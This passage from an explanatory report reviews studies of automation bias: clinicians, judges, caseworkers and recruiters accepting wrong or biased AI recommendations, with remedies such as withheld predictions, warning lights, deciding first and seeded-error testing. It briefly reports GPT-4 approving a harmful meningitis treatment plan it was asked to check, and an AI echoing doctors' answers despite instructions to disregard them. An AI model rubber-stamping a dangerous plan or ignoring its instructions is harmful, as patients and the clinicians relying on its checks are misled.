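|---|---|---|---|
| **Where the AI was usually wrong** | | | |
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| **Where the AI was usually right** | | | |
| Right treatment decisions | 76% | 81% | 83% |

Withholding the wrong predictions brought unneeded treatments back to the level seen when clinicians worked alone, but missed treatments stayed at 42%, compared with 31% without AI. If clinicians had ignored the message, as Wang's calculation assumes, they would have made about 62% of decisions correctly. They got 55% right, but the difference was not statistically significant. Jabbour and colleagues compared each AI condition only with clinicians working alone, so they did not test whether the improvement from 50% to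 55% could be due to chance.

The most likely explanation is that clinicians took a missing score to mean that the disease was absent. To prevent this, the researchers had required clinicians in the withholding group to confirm, before seeing any AI output, that the AI "may or may not believe the patient has the condition". Clinicians couldn't continue until they chose that answer. Even so, a patient with a score of 85 for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may look like a patient with only heart failure. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that the visible predictions come to mind more easily and so seem more likely. They cite an earlier experiment on wildlife conservation in which withholding did reduce the harm from wrong AI output, but participants there saw either all of the AI's output for an item or none of it. Withholding one score while showing two others may be more misleading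 than withholding all three.

Withholding appeared to affect clinicians' diagnoses less than their treatment decisions, which they recorded separately. Diagnostic accuracy was 63% when clinicians worked alone, 53% with wrong predictions and 62% with withholding. Missed diagnoses rose from 39% to 46%, though not significantly, and false diagnoses fell from 28% to 21%. Jabbour and colleagues had chosen diagnostic accuracy as their main outcome before the study began, so the evidence that withholding increases missed disease is weaker than the treatment results alone suggest. Still, both sets of results suggest that clinicians became less willing to say that a disease was present. Jabbour and colleagues note that in acute respiratory failure, a missed treatment may be more dangerous than an unneeded one.

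Weighting the treatment results by how common each kind of prediction was gives a rough estimate of the overall effect. The AI was usually wrong on 28 of its 135 predictions, or 21%. With that mix, clinicians would make about 73% of decisions correctly without the AI, 75% with all predictions shown and 77% with the doubtful ones withheld. Withholding doubtful predictions looks the most accurate of the three, despite the missed treatments.

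A real hospital would probably gain less. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to choose which predictions to hide, and only about 11% of the hidden predictions were correct. A working system would have to estimate which predictions are wrong from signs such as a score close to the threshold, so it would show some wrong predictions and hide more right ones. Hiding a wrong prediction raised accuracy by about 5 points, but hiding a right one would lower it by at least 5, since clinicians were 81% accurate when shown right predictions and 76% accurate with no AI. A filter that hid as many right predictions as wrong ones would therefore have roughly no net benefit.

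The researchers also looked at how the results varied with profession and previous experience:

| Right treatment decisions where the AI was usually wrong | Clinicians | Alone | Predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | 66 | 66% | 48% | 61% |
| Physicians | 191 | 62% | 52% | 54% |
| Had used decision support | 78 | 61% | 52% | 61% |
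| Had not used decision support | 181 | 64% | 52% | 55% |

Nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost more accuracy than physicians when shown wrong predictions, and regained more when the system withheld them. With those predictions withheld, clinicians who had used decision support before were as accurate as when they worked alone. Their rate of missed treatments was 2 points higher than when they worked alone, compared with 13 points higher for clinicians without that experience.

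This might mean that people learn from experience how to interpret a withheld answer. The experienced clinicians also tended to be older, and were more likely to be men and to be physicians. Being physicians probably doesn't explain their better recovery, because physicians overall recovered less than other clinicians. But the researchers did not test any of these differences for significance, and the margins of error are very wide (from 40% to 79% for experienced clinicians in the withholding condition). The survey also asked only whether clinicians had ever interacted with a clinical decision support tool, which could include a simple drug alert as well as an AI that sometimes withholds its answer.

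### Warning signals

A system can also show a doubtful recommendation with a warning. The clinician can still use the advice if it is good, and there is no blank space on the screen to misread as a negative result.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested such a warning. The study is by the team that ran the trial in Pakistan in which planted errors lowered AI-trained physicians' diagnostic scores. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw a behavioural nudge, which is a cue that steers attention without restricting choice. The panel showed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests at the top, and each recommendation came with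 a numerical rating and a coloured light.

Physicians who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that the nudge helped in this setting, though the interval ranges from a trivial benefit to a very large one.

The score covers all six cases together, and the abstract doesn't report separate results for correct and wrong recommendations. If the nudge made no difference on the three cases with correct recommendations, physicians must have gained about 15 points on the three with wrong ones. They might instead have gained 20 points on the cases with wrong recommendations and lost 5 on the others because the lights made them doubt good advice. Either pattern would give an average gain close to 7.6 points, but the second would lower average scores in a clinic where fewer than one recommendation in five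 was wrong. At an error rate of 10%, the average drop would be 2.5 points.

According to the trial's registration, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each rated their confidence in the recommendation, and the average determined the colour of the signal light. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only if all three models gave 100%. GPT-5.1 had also supplied the recommendation, while the other two models came from different companies.

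Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90%. If two models rate a wrong recommendation at 98% and the third rates it at 60%, the average is about 85% and the light turns red, so one low rating can be enough to trigger a warning. If all three make the same mistake and give ratings of 95%, the light is orange, as it would be for a sound recommendation with the same ratings. The physician cannot tell the two apart, and may be more confident in the error because three models appear to have checked it. This danger is realistic, since GPT-4 approved GPT-3.5's harmful plan for treating meningitis when Schwartz and colleagues asked it to check the plan.

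The errors in the trial were probably easier to detect than those in practice, because the researchers had inserted them. GPT-5.1 was rating advice it would not normally have given, so it had a good chance of detecting the errors. When a model makes its own error, the gap in its knowledge that caused the error may also lead it to rate the error highly. The other two models would still offer some protection, unless they had the same gap. Testing the signal on mistakes ChatGPT made on its own would show how much of the benefit remains.

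It is also unclear which part of the nudge worked, since every physician in the treatment group saw both the accuracy figure and the lights. The accuracy figure could even have made physicians who relied on it trust the recommendations too much, because a model may score very well on standard tests, but half of its recommendations in this trial were wrong. The lights are more likely to have helped, because they differed from case to case and showed physicians which recommendations to examine closely.

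### Deciding before or after seeing the AI's answer

A hospital can require clinicians to record a diagnosis before they see the AI's recommendation. This should reduce anchoring on the AI's answer and make any disagreement obvious.

Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to one order or the other. Everyone made two decisions about each image, to keep the effort equal between groups. When the AI was wrong, both the public and the physicians did worse if they had seen its answer first. In *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, Xu said that physicians deferred particularly strongly when a written explanation came first. This is further reason to doubt that physicians were immune to the AI's errors.

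A trial with American doctors seems to point the other way. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) gave 70 doctors up to six written cases and a version of GPT-4 instructed to work alongside a clinician. One group saw the AI's diagnoses and suggested next steps before giving their own. The other group answered first, then pasted their answers into the system, which replied with its own analysis and a comparison of the two. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the diagnoses, the supporting and opposing evidence, and the next steps.

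Doctors scored 85% when they saw the AI first. Those who decided first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. The difference between the two orders was not significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of deciding first to 7.6 points in favour of seeing the AI first. Doctors who saw the AI first did score significantly higher, by 8.9 points, on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts of the answer that would most directly affect a patient.

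*Calibrating Reliance*, a paper by Cabitza, Campagner and Tontini for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), combined six experiments with more than 300 medical professionals. They read knee scans, spinal X-rays, ECGs and three kinds of endoscopy video or image, and gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer in 28% of cases, ranging from 13% for the knee scans to 44% for the spinal X-rays. This tendency to keep the first answer could explain why deciding first has drawbacks.

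The pooled results imply that professionals who were initially right kept their answer despite wrong advice about 85% of the time (relative self-reliance). When they were initially wrong and the AI was right, they switched only about 35% of the time (relative AI reliance). Küper's dermatologists, who also decided before seeing the AI's advice, showed the same pattern more strongly. Cabitza and colleagues conclude that ignoring good advice was a bigger problem than following bad advice. The AI was about 80% accurate in most of the experiments, but it improved the professionals' accuracy by only 2 points according to the abstract, or 3.5 according to the pooled analysis.

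No group saw the AI's answer first, so this doesn't prove that deciding first makes people more reluctant to follow it. But the pattern fits what Cabitza and colleagues call self-anchoring, the tendency to anchor on one's own first guess. Spitzer and colleagues also cite earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions improved doctors' accuracy if they arrived before the doctor had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference if they arrived later.

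These results conflict much less than they appear to, because the studies measure different things. If seeing the AI's answer first makes people more likely to accept it, they will accept more of its answers, both right and wrong. Xu's finding concerns cases where the AI was wrong, which is where deciding before seeing its answer should help most. Everett and colleagues planted no errors, and their AI scored 87% on its own, so most of its recommendations were worth accepting.

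The example of the clinician with the 100 X-rays shows how both findings can be true. Suppose the original figures are for when the clinician decides before seeing the AI's answer, and that seeing the answer first makes them accept more of its recommendations, both right and wrong. The figures for seeing the AI's answer first are invented.

| | Decides first | Sees the AI first |
|---|---|---|
| Ends up with the AI's right answer where wrong alone | 12 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
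| Ends up with the AI's wrong answer where right alone | 5 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| False agreement rate | 55% | 75% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time | 77% | 79% |
| Accuracy if the AI is right 50% of the time | 65% | 59% |

Clinicians agree with fewer wrong recommendations when they decide before seeing the AI's answer. With the 80% accurate AI, however, their overall accuracy is higher when they see its answer first, though deciding first would be more accurate if half the recommendations were wrong. Before choosing an order, a hospital therefore needs to know how accurate its system is on its own patients, and whether the errors caused by seeing the AI first would be more dangerous than the errors prevented.

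The trial by Everett and colleagues also had a flaw that put deciding first at a disadvantage. When the doctor answered first, the AI received that answer before giving its own, and although it was instructed to disregard the doctor's answer, it often didn't. The AI's list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of 29 such cases, compared with 3% of 29 matched cases where the AI answered first. If a doctor had missed the right diagnosis, the AI was therefore less likely to supply it, and its agreement could have made the doctor more confident in the mistake.

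The comparison has other weaknesses. Only 27 doctors saw the AI first, and 43 saw it second. Six of those 43 did not follow the procedure for every case; some, for example, pasted in the case without their own answer. The trial was also too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about 10 points between the two orders.

Deciding first did not protect every doctor from the AI's influence either. After seeing its output, doctors improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. The changes helped overall on these cases, where the AI was usually right, but they show that a doctor can still abandon a sound plan after recording it.

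Deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation may also take longer. Doctors spent an average of 688 seconds on a case when they decided first and 631 when they saw the AI first. The difference was not statistically significant overall, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant once the researchers excluded the six doctors who had not followed the procedure. An extra minute and a half may be acceptable for a difficult diagnosis, but not for each of the hundred scans a radiologist reads in a day. A department could reserve the procedure for cases where an error would be most serious.

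Zewe's article suggests asking clinicians for a diagnosis first and then using the AI to point out other conditions worth considering. Everett's results suggest that the software in such a system should generate its answer before it receives the clinician's, and keep that answer hidden until the clinician has finished. The two judgements would then be independent, and a disagreement would be a reason to reconsider the diagnosis.

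## Reviewers outside medicine

Caseworkers, judges, officials and recruiters also make final decisions after seeing an AI recommendation. Several clinical findings probably apply to them, because those findings concern checking recommendations in general. Reviewers who would have decided correctly alone are likely to accept fewer wrong recommendations, and those who find checking laborious or expect the tool to be right are likely to accept more. Reviewers who distrust every recommendation will probably reject good advice along with bad. The clinical percentages are unlikely to carry over, because a false agreement rate depends on how hard the cases are and how plausible the errors look.

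### Decisions without a clear right answer

A biopsy can usually show whether a radiologist was right about a lump, but no comparable test shows whether a child-protection agency should have investigated a family, and experts may still disagree about it years later. For many decisions, evidence is also available for only one of the two choices, which statisticians call the selective labels problem. For example, a judge may find out whether someone released without bail commits another crime, but can't find out what someone required to post cash bail would have done without it.

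*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) shows how a randomised trial can get around the problem. The trial was in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a tool called the Public Safety Assessment scores arrested people on their age and criminal history. A formula turns the scores into a recommendation for cash bail or for release without it. The researchers randomly selected the hearings at which the judge received the recommendation.

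Suppose there were 1,000 hearings of each kind, with these invented results:

| | Judge alone | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Released without bail, new arrest | 150 | 140 |
| Released without bail, no new arrest | 550 | 540 |
| Cash bail, behaviour without it unknown | 300 | 320 |

Because of the random selection, both groups should include about the same number of people who would stay out of trouble if released. With the recommendation, the judge released 10 fewer of them and so must have demanded unnecessary bail from 10 more. The judge also released 10 fewer people who went on to a new arrest. These changes cancel out, so the recommendation did not change the total number of mistakes, although that total cannot be known for either group.

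In the real trial, the recommendations did not significantly improve the judge's decisions either. The judge went against them in slightly more than 30% of cases, and seeing them raised the judge's agreement with them by only 5.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval roughly 2 to 10). Following every recommendation would have led to worse decisions than the judge's own, with more unnecessary bail. In medicine, by contrast, reviewers often reduce accuracy by overruling a very accurate AI.

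The result comes from interim data in one county, and the trial may have affected the judge. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) argues that the design of such experiments can change how strongly judges respond to risk scores. For example, a judge who gets a score at only some hearings may never come to depend on it.

In hiring, a recommendation can do harm without being wrong about anybody. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, analysed 1,526 decisions by 528 people recruited online. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three candidates to interview. Four of the résumés were about equally strong, two from White men and two from Black, Hispanic or Asian men. The fifth candidate was clearly unqualified. Participants made one decision alone and the others with simulated AI recommendations. The table gives the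 estimated chance that they chose more White candidates than candidates from the other group:

| AI recommendation | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| One candidate from each group | 49% | 54% |
| Only the White candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group's candidates | 9% | 14% |

Participants also copied milder bias. The researchers measured how often three real language models preferred White candidates and built recommendations with the same bias. For high-status jobs, these recommendations favoured White candidates about 74% of the time, and participants favoured them 75% of the time.

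Because the four candidates were equally qualified, no single choice was a mistake, and using the AI's preference to break a tie was arguably reasonable. The experiment therefore measures copied bias rather than false agreement. A recruiter could defend each shortlist and still exclude one group almost entirely, which an employer would notice only by comparing many shortlists. Hiring experience made no difference to how far participants followed the AI. This doesn't conflict with the clinical evidence on skill, because there was no error for a skilled recruiter to spot.

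### Skill, training and access to the evidence

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, made it possible to study whether trained staff notice bad scores in their real work. Hotline workers decided whether reports of child abuse or neglect needed an investigation. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20, which a model calculated from county records. The riskiest calls were labeled "mandatory", and workers needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate them. For over a year, the fault fed the model wrong values, often zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were wrong.

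De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from before and after the tool was introduced.

| Calls | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| All calls with a "mandatory" label | 66% |
| Calls with the label by mistake | 57% |
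| Displayed score of 11–15, too low | Almost 60% |
| Displayed score of 11–15, correct or too high | About 30% |

Workers investigated calls whose scores were too low about twice as often as other calls with the same displayed score, so they were not simply following the tool. Among the calls that should have had the mandatory label, they investigated roughly the same share (about 71%) whatever score they saw. Later visits to the families suggest that this was good judgement. Among investigated calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of the families whose score had been too low, but for only 15% of the others.

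The tool still influenced the workers. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the calls that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards they investigated 71%. They also investigated 57% of the calls with a mistaken label. This isn't comparable to the 39% false agreement rate in the wound-care experiment, because a call could deserve an investigation without deserving the label. The calls with mistaken labels were less risky than the true mandatory ones, so workers would probably have investigated fewer of them without the label, though the data can't show how many fewer.

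Except at the highest scores, hotline workers were better at catching scores that were too low than scores that were too high. NHS screening readers showed the opposite pattern, missing cancers the AI had not marked but correctly dismissing many of its false alarms. This may be because a hotline worker hears an allegation about a particular child whatever the score, whereas nothing directs a radiologist to an unmarked cancer.

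De-Arteaga and colleagues credit two features of the workers' situation. The workers could look up the same records that the model was supposed to use, so they might see a family history that the faulty score had left out. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. It is unknown whether people who start the job with a score on the screen would do as well, and the same question applies to clinicians who train with AI from the start.

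But the fault was an unusually favourable test. De-Arteaga and colleagues counted a score as wrong if the model would have produced a different score with correct records. A score calculated from correct records can still be wrong about a family, and workers would be much less likely to discover that by looking at the records again. Some details, such as who the suspected abuser was, also changed as cases developed, so some recalculated scores may have included information that the workers didn't have. De-Arteaga and colleagues think this mattered much less than the fault.

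In one experiment, how often untrained reviewers caught errors depended heavily on the kind of error. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 Americans on a crowdworking site to check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Each participant saw ten tables, each with a proposed figure, and decided whether the figure was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. Participants caught 82% of the spelling errors, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise.

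The false agreement rate was 18% for the easiest errors and 69% for the hardest. The reporting rules were in the tutorial and at the bottom of every screen, but participants apparently couldn't apply them. On one table where the proposed figure was right, only 21% accepted it, because recognizing that it was right also took specialist knowledge. The study had no group without AI suggestions, so some of the errors may be due only to the difficulty of the task. Still, the results suggest that caseworkers who review benefit decisions need practice in applying the benefit rules, and that an on-screen link to the rules is a poor substitute.

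Wilson and colleagues tested something closer to the unconscious-bias training that many employers use. Some participants took a test of their automatic associations between race and status before reading the résumés. They appeared about 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant. The test included no instruction in judging candidates, so the result is little evidence of whether training recruiters in selection would help.

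### Freedom to disagree

Physicians in the wound-care experiment accepted fewer wrong recommendations than comparable nurses, possibly because they were more used to making the final decision. Outside medicine, a reviewer's rank matters mainly because it affects whether they have the authority to overrule the tool and how hard it is for them to use it. A judge can reject a bail recommendation outright, while Allegheny's hotline workers needed a supervisor's approval. The workers still declined to investigate about a third of the calls labelled mandatory, so reviewers evidently don't need high rank to disagree, though the figures don't show how many more calls the workers would have turned down if they had been free to decide alone.

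Beck and colleagues directly tested whether people disagree less when disagreeing takes more work. Half of their participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the correct one. Those who had to enter corrections accepted more wrong figures, as one would expect from people avoiding extra work, but they also rejected fewer right ones. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, but there was no clear difference in a regression that included other factors.

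Beck and colleagues mainly emphasize that the extra step made errors harder to catch, but it may also have made some participants think again. Someone who doubts a correct figure may realize it is right when they try to find a better one. If a tool is usually right, preventing such mistakes could outweigh the additional errors that slip through. In a benefits office, though, the two kinds of mistake would often affect different people, and a wrongly refused claimant gains nothing from the office's higher average accuracy. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the AI's answers and another correct those the first group rejects. A caseworker could then object to a recommendation without adding to their own workload.

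Reviewers who are free to disagree with recommendations may do so unevenly. De-Arteaga and colleagues describe research on sentencing in Maryland, where clerical errors made some recommendations wrong. Judges tended to follow sentences that were mistakenly low for violent offences and to discount those that were mistakenly high. They also cite a study of bail in Kentucky, in which judges overruled recommendations based on low or moderate risk more often for Black defendants than for White ones. In Allegheny County, by contrast, De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' willingness to follow the tool added to racial disparities. An organisation that tracks only how often its reviewers disagree with the AI could miss a racial difference like the one in Kentucky.

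### Expectations of the tool

The wound-care participants rated the system only after using it. Beck and colleagues measured attitudes to AI and automation a week before the task, in what looked like an unrelated survey. People with more favourable attitudes later accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent.

This is better evidence that expectations come before false agreement, but it has two weaknesses. Only 1,230 of the 2,784 participants had taken the survey, and people who like AI may differ from sceptics in other ways. The task also favoured sceptics, because Beck and colleagues measured accuracy on seven tables and the proposed figure was wrong in four of them. Rejecting every figure would have scored 57%, and accepting every figure only 43%. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, so they might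 well have been less accurate than the enthusiasts with a tool that was right nine times in ten.

Reviewers can also be influenced by a tool they rate poorly. In the hiring experiment, participants who thought the recommendations were good or important followed them more closely. But those who rated them as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour White candidates for high-status jobs when the AI recommended only candidates from the other group. Participants gave these ratings afterwards, so some may have been unaware of the AI's influence or reluctant to admit it.

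Other experiments have found no special deference to algorithms. In three Dutch experiments, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, people assessed teachers with the help of a prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The participants in the third were civil servants. None of the experiments found that people followed the prediction more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert. The chest X-ray study by Gaube and colleagues had a similar result. Neither result shows that reviewers resist wrong advice, because they may defer too readily to both people and algorithms.

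The second Dutch experiment did find a different bias. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert. The civil servants did not show this pattern, but they took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. The scandal may have made them unusually alert to discrimination.

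### Real work, caseloads and feedback

The hotline workers and the judge, who were doing their own jobs, seem much more independent than the crowdworkers. Ziadeh and Knoche noticed a similar pattern in about a dozen studies in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025). Most of those that found automation bias used crowdworkers, or experts doing a task unrelated to their work. Three studies of experts doing a realistic task found much weaker evidence of it, and four others found none. Ziadeh and Knoche suggest that much of the bias in earlier studies came from participants who had no reason to review the recommendations properly.

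Motivation is one plausible cause, but experts doing their usual work also know more about the task. Many of the studies that found bias asked people to predict the future, such as whether a criminal would reoffend, and such predictions are harder to check than a diagnosis. The survey also refers to nine studies with automation bias but describes ten. Beck and colleagues offered half of their crowdworkers a chance of a bonus for accuracy, which made no clear difference. But the bonus was only 75 pence, for the top tenth, so this is weak evidence against the importance of motivation.

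Evidence from medicine gives a stronger reason for caution. The Kronoberg doctors accepted nearly half of the ECG program's wrong labels even though they were treating their own patients. Real responsibility probably helps, but it doesn't give reviewers knowledge or time they lack.

Time is often short in public services. In the pathology experiment, a countdown seemed to make experts rely slightly more on the AI, and a caseworker with a long queue may well do the same. When capacity is limited, an error in one case can also affect another. Allegheny County investigated about 45% of calls both before and after it introduced the tool, probably because it was already investigating as many as its staff could handle. If a mistaken score adds one family to the list in such an agency, another family may lose its place, whereas a radiologist who accepts a false alarm seldom deprives another patient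 of a scan so directly.

Reviewers outside medicine may also get too little feedback to learn when a tool fails. Beck and colleagues made the first three figures the AI proposed all correct for some participants and all wrong for others. They expected this to shape participants' later trust, but it had no clear effect. The experiment does not seem to have included any feedback on those figures, so people who missed the early errors had no reason to trust the AI less. Failures did change behaviour in Bahner's spacecraft experiment, where the experimenter pointed them out.

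Real feedback can be misleading. If a recruiter follows an AI's recommendation to reject a good applicant, nobody learns that the applicant would have done well. But if the recruiter overrides the AI and hires someone who then fails in the job, everyone finds out. The recruiter therefore sees evidence of mistaken overrides and almost none of mistaken rejections, and could come to trust the tool more than it deserves, even while paying close attention to the feedback.

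### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias. Its strictest rules for permitted uses of AI apply to "high-risk" systems, which include many used in welfare, policing and the courts. *BiasLab* (2026), a study of bias in language models, notes that AI for recruitment and for filtering candidates is also high-risk.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies that develop high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Reviewers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret and overrule its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, defined as the "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on the system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary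 competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a maximum false agreement rate or a method for measuring it.

The Act as adopted in 2024 applied these requirements to most high-risk systems from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until, at the latest, 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and welfare, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The current amended text of the Act gives the date that applies.

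Experiments suggest that reviewers can be aware of automation bias and still follow wrong recommendations. Skitka and Bahner told their students that the automated aid could fail, but many still relied on it when it did. In the hiring experiment, participants who had a low opinion of the AI's recommendations still copied its bias. An on-screen warning or a training slide might therefore make reviewers aware of the bias without enabling them to counter it.

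The power to overrule a system also does little good if reviewers can't tell when to use it. Allegheny's workers came closest to the oversight that Article 14 describes, since they could see the underlying records, had experience of deciding without the tool and could reject its strongest recommendations. Beck's participants could reject any figure, half of them without entering a correction, but overall they still accepted more than two-thirds of the errors that took an understanding of the rules to spot. None of these experiments tested compliance with the Act, so an office would have to measure for itself whether its reviewers meet the requirements.

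### Testing reviewers with seeded errors

A seeded error is a wrong recommendation that an organisation inserts on purpose to see whether reviewers catch it. Beck and colleagues suggest placing these errors throughout a task instead of only at the start, to check that people are still paying attention.

In a hypothetical benefits office, 20 caseworkers each review ten AI recommendations a day. To test them, the office first collects old claims whose correct outcome is well established, ideally because several experienced assessors independently agreed on it. It attaches a wrong recommendation to some of these claims and mixes them with current ones. The caseworkers know they are being tested, but not on which claims. A supervisor intercepts each test decision before it can affect a payment.

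If caseworkers accept 39% of the seeded errors, the office still needs to know how far chance could have affected that figure. The usual approximation for a 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the observed false agreement rate and n is the number of independent seeded errors.

| Seeded errors | Margin around 39% | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | ±17 points | 22% to 56% |
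| 100 | ±10 points | 29% to 49% |
| 350 | ±5 points | 34% to 44% |

With 30 seeded errors, the office could not tell whether its caseworkers accept about a fifth of wrong recommendations or more than half. If one recommendation in 50 is a seeded error, the office will collect 100 of them in 25 working days. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the acceptance rate from 39% to 29% after a training course, the office would need about 350 seeded errors before the course and another 350 after it.

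The margins assume that the errors are independent. If all 20 caseworkers see the same five wrong recommendations, the office collects 100 decisions but tests only five errors, and the result could depend on whether those five are obvious. The mix of error types also affects the result. Beck's participants would have had a false agreement rate of 18% on a test of only spelling errors and 69% on a test of only misapplied rules. Seeded errors should therefore resemble the mistakes the system makes, in about the same proportions.

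The office should also give some of the same claims to caseworkers who see no recommendation. If 21% of them make the same mistake, the AI would account for about 18 of the 39 points. The margin of error would be about 12 points with 100 decisions made with a recommendation and 100 without. The office also needs to include old claims with correct recommendations, because otherwise a caseworker who rejects every recommendation would get a perfect score.

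Three seeded errors per person, as in the wound-care experiment, are far too few for an office to identify its weakest reviewers. If 210 people each had a 39% chance of accepting each error, about 48 would catch all three and about 12 would accept all three by chance. Real differences between reviewers would also be hard to detect. Suppose one reviewer accepts 29% of wrong recommendations in the long run and another accepts 46%, the averages for people with and without a wound-care certificate. The better reviewer would score higher in only about half of three-error tests, tie in 30% and score lower in 19%. At one seeded error in 50 recommendations, a caseworker in the benefits office would take 150 working days to see 30 seeded errors, and the margin of error on that person's acceptance rate would still be about 17 points.

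Some decisions don't allow this kind of test. A court can't put an invented defendant in a bail hearing, so it would have to use written cases, which lack the pressure of a real hearing. To test whether recruiters copy an AI's bias, an employer could show different recruiters the same equally strong résumés and change only which candidates the AI recommends. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, changing the recommendations moved the chance of favouring White candidates for high-status jobs from 9% to 90%.

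Seeded errors can also give reviewers some of the feedback they otherwise lack. Caseworkers can learn where the system tends to fail if the office tells them which errors they accepted. The feedback should also include the correct recommendations they rejected, or they may learn only to distrust the system.
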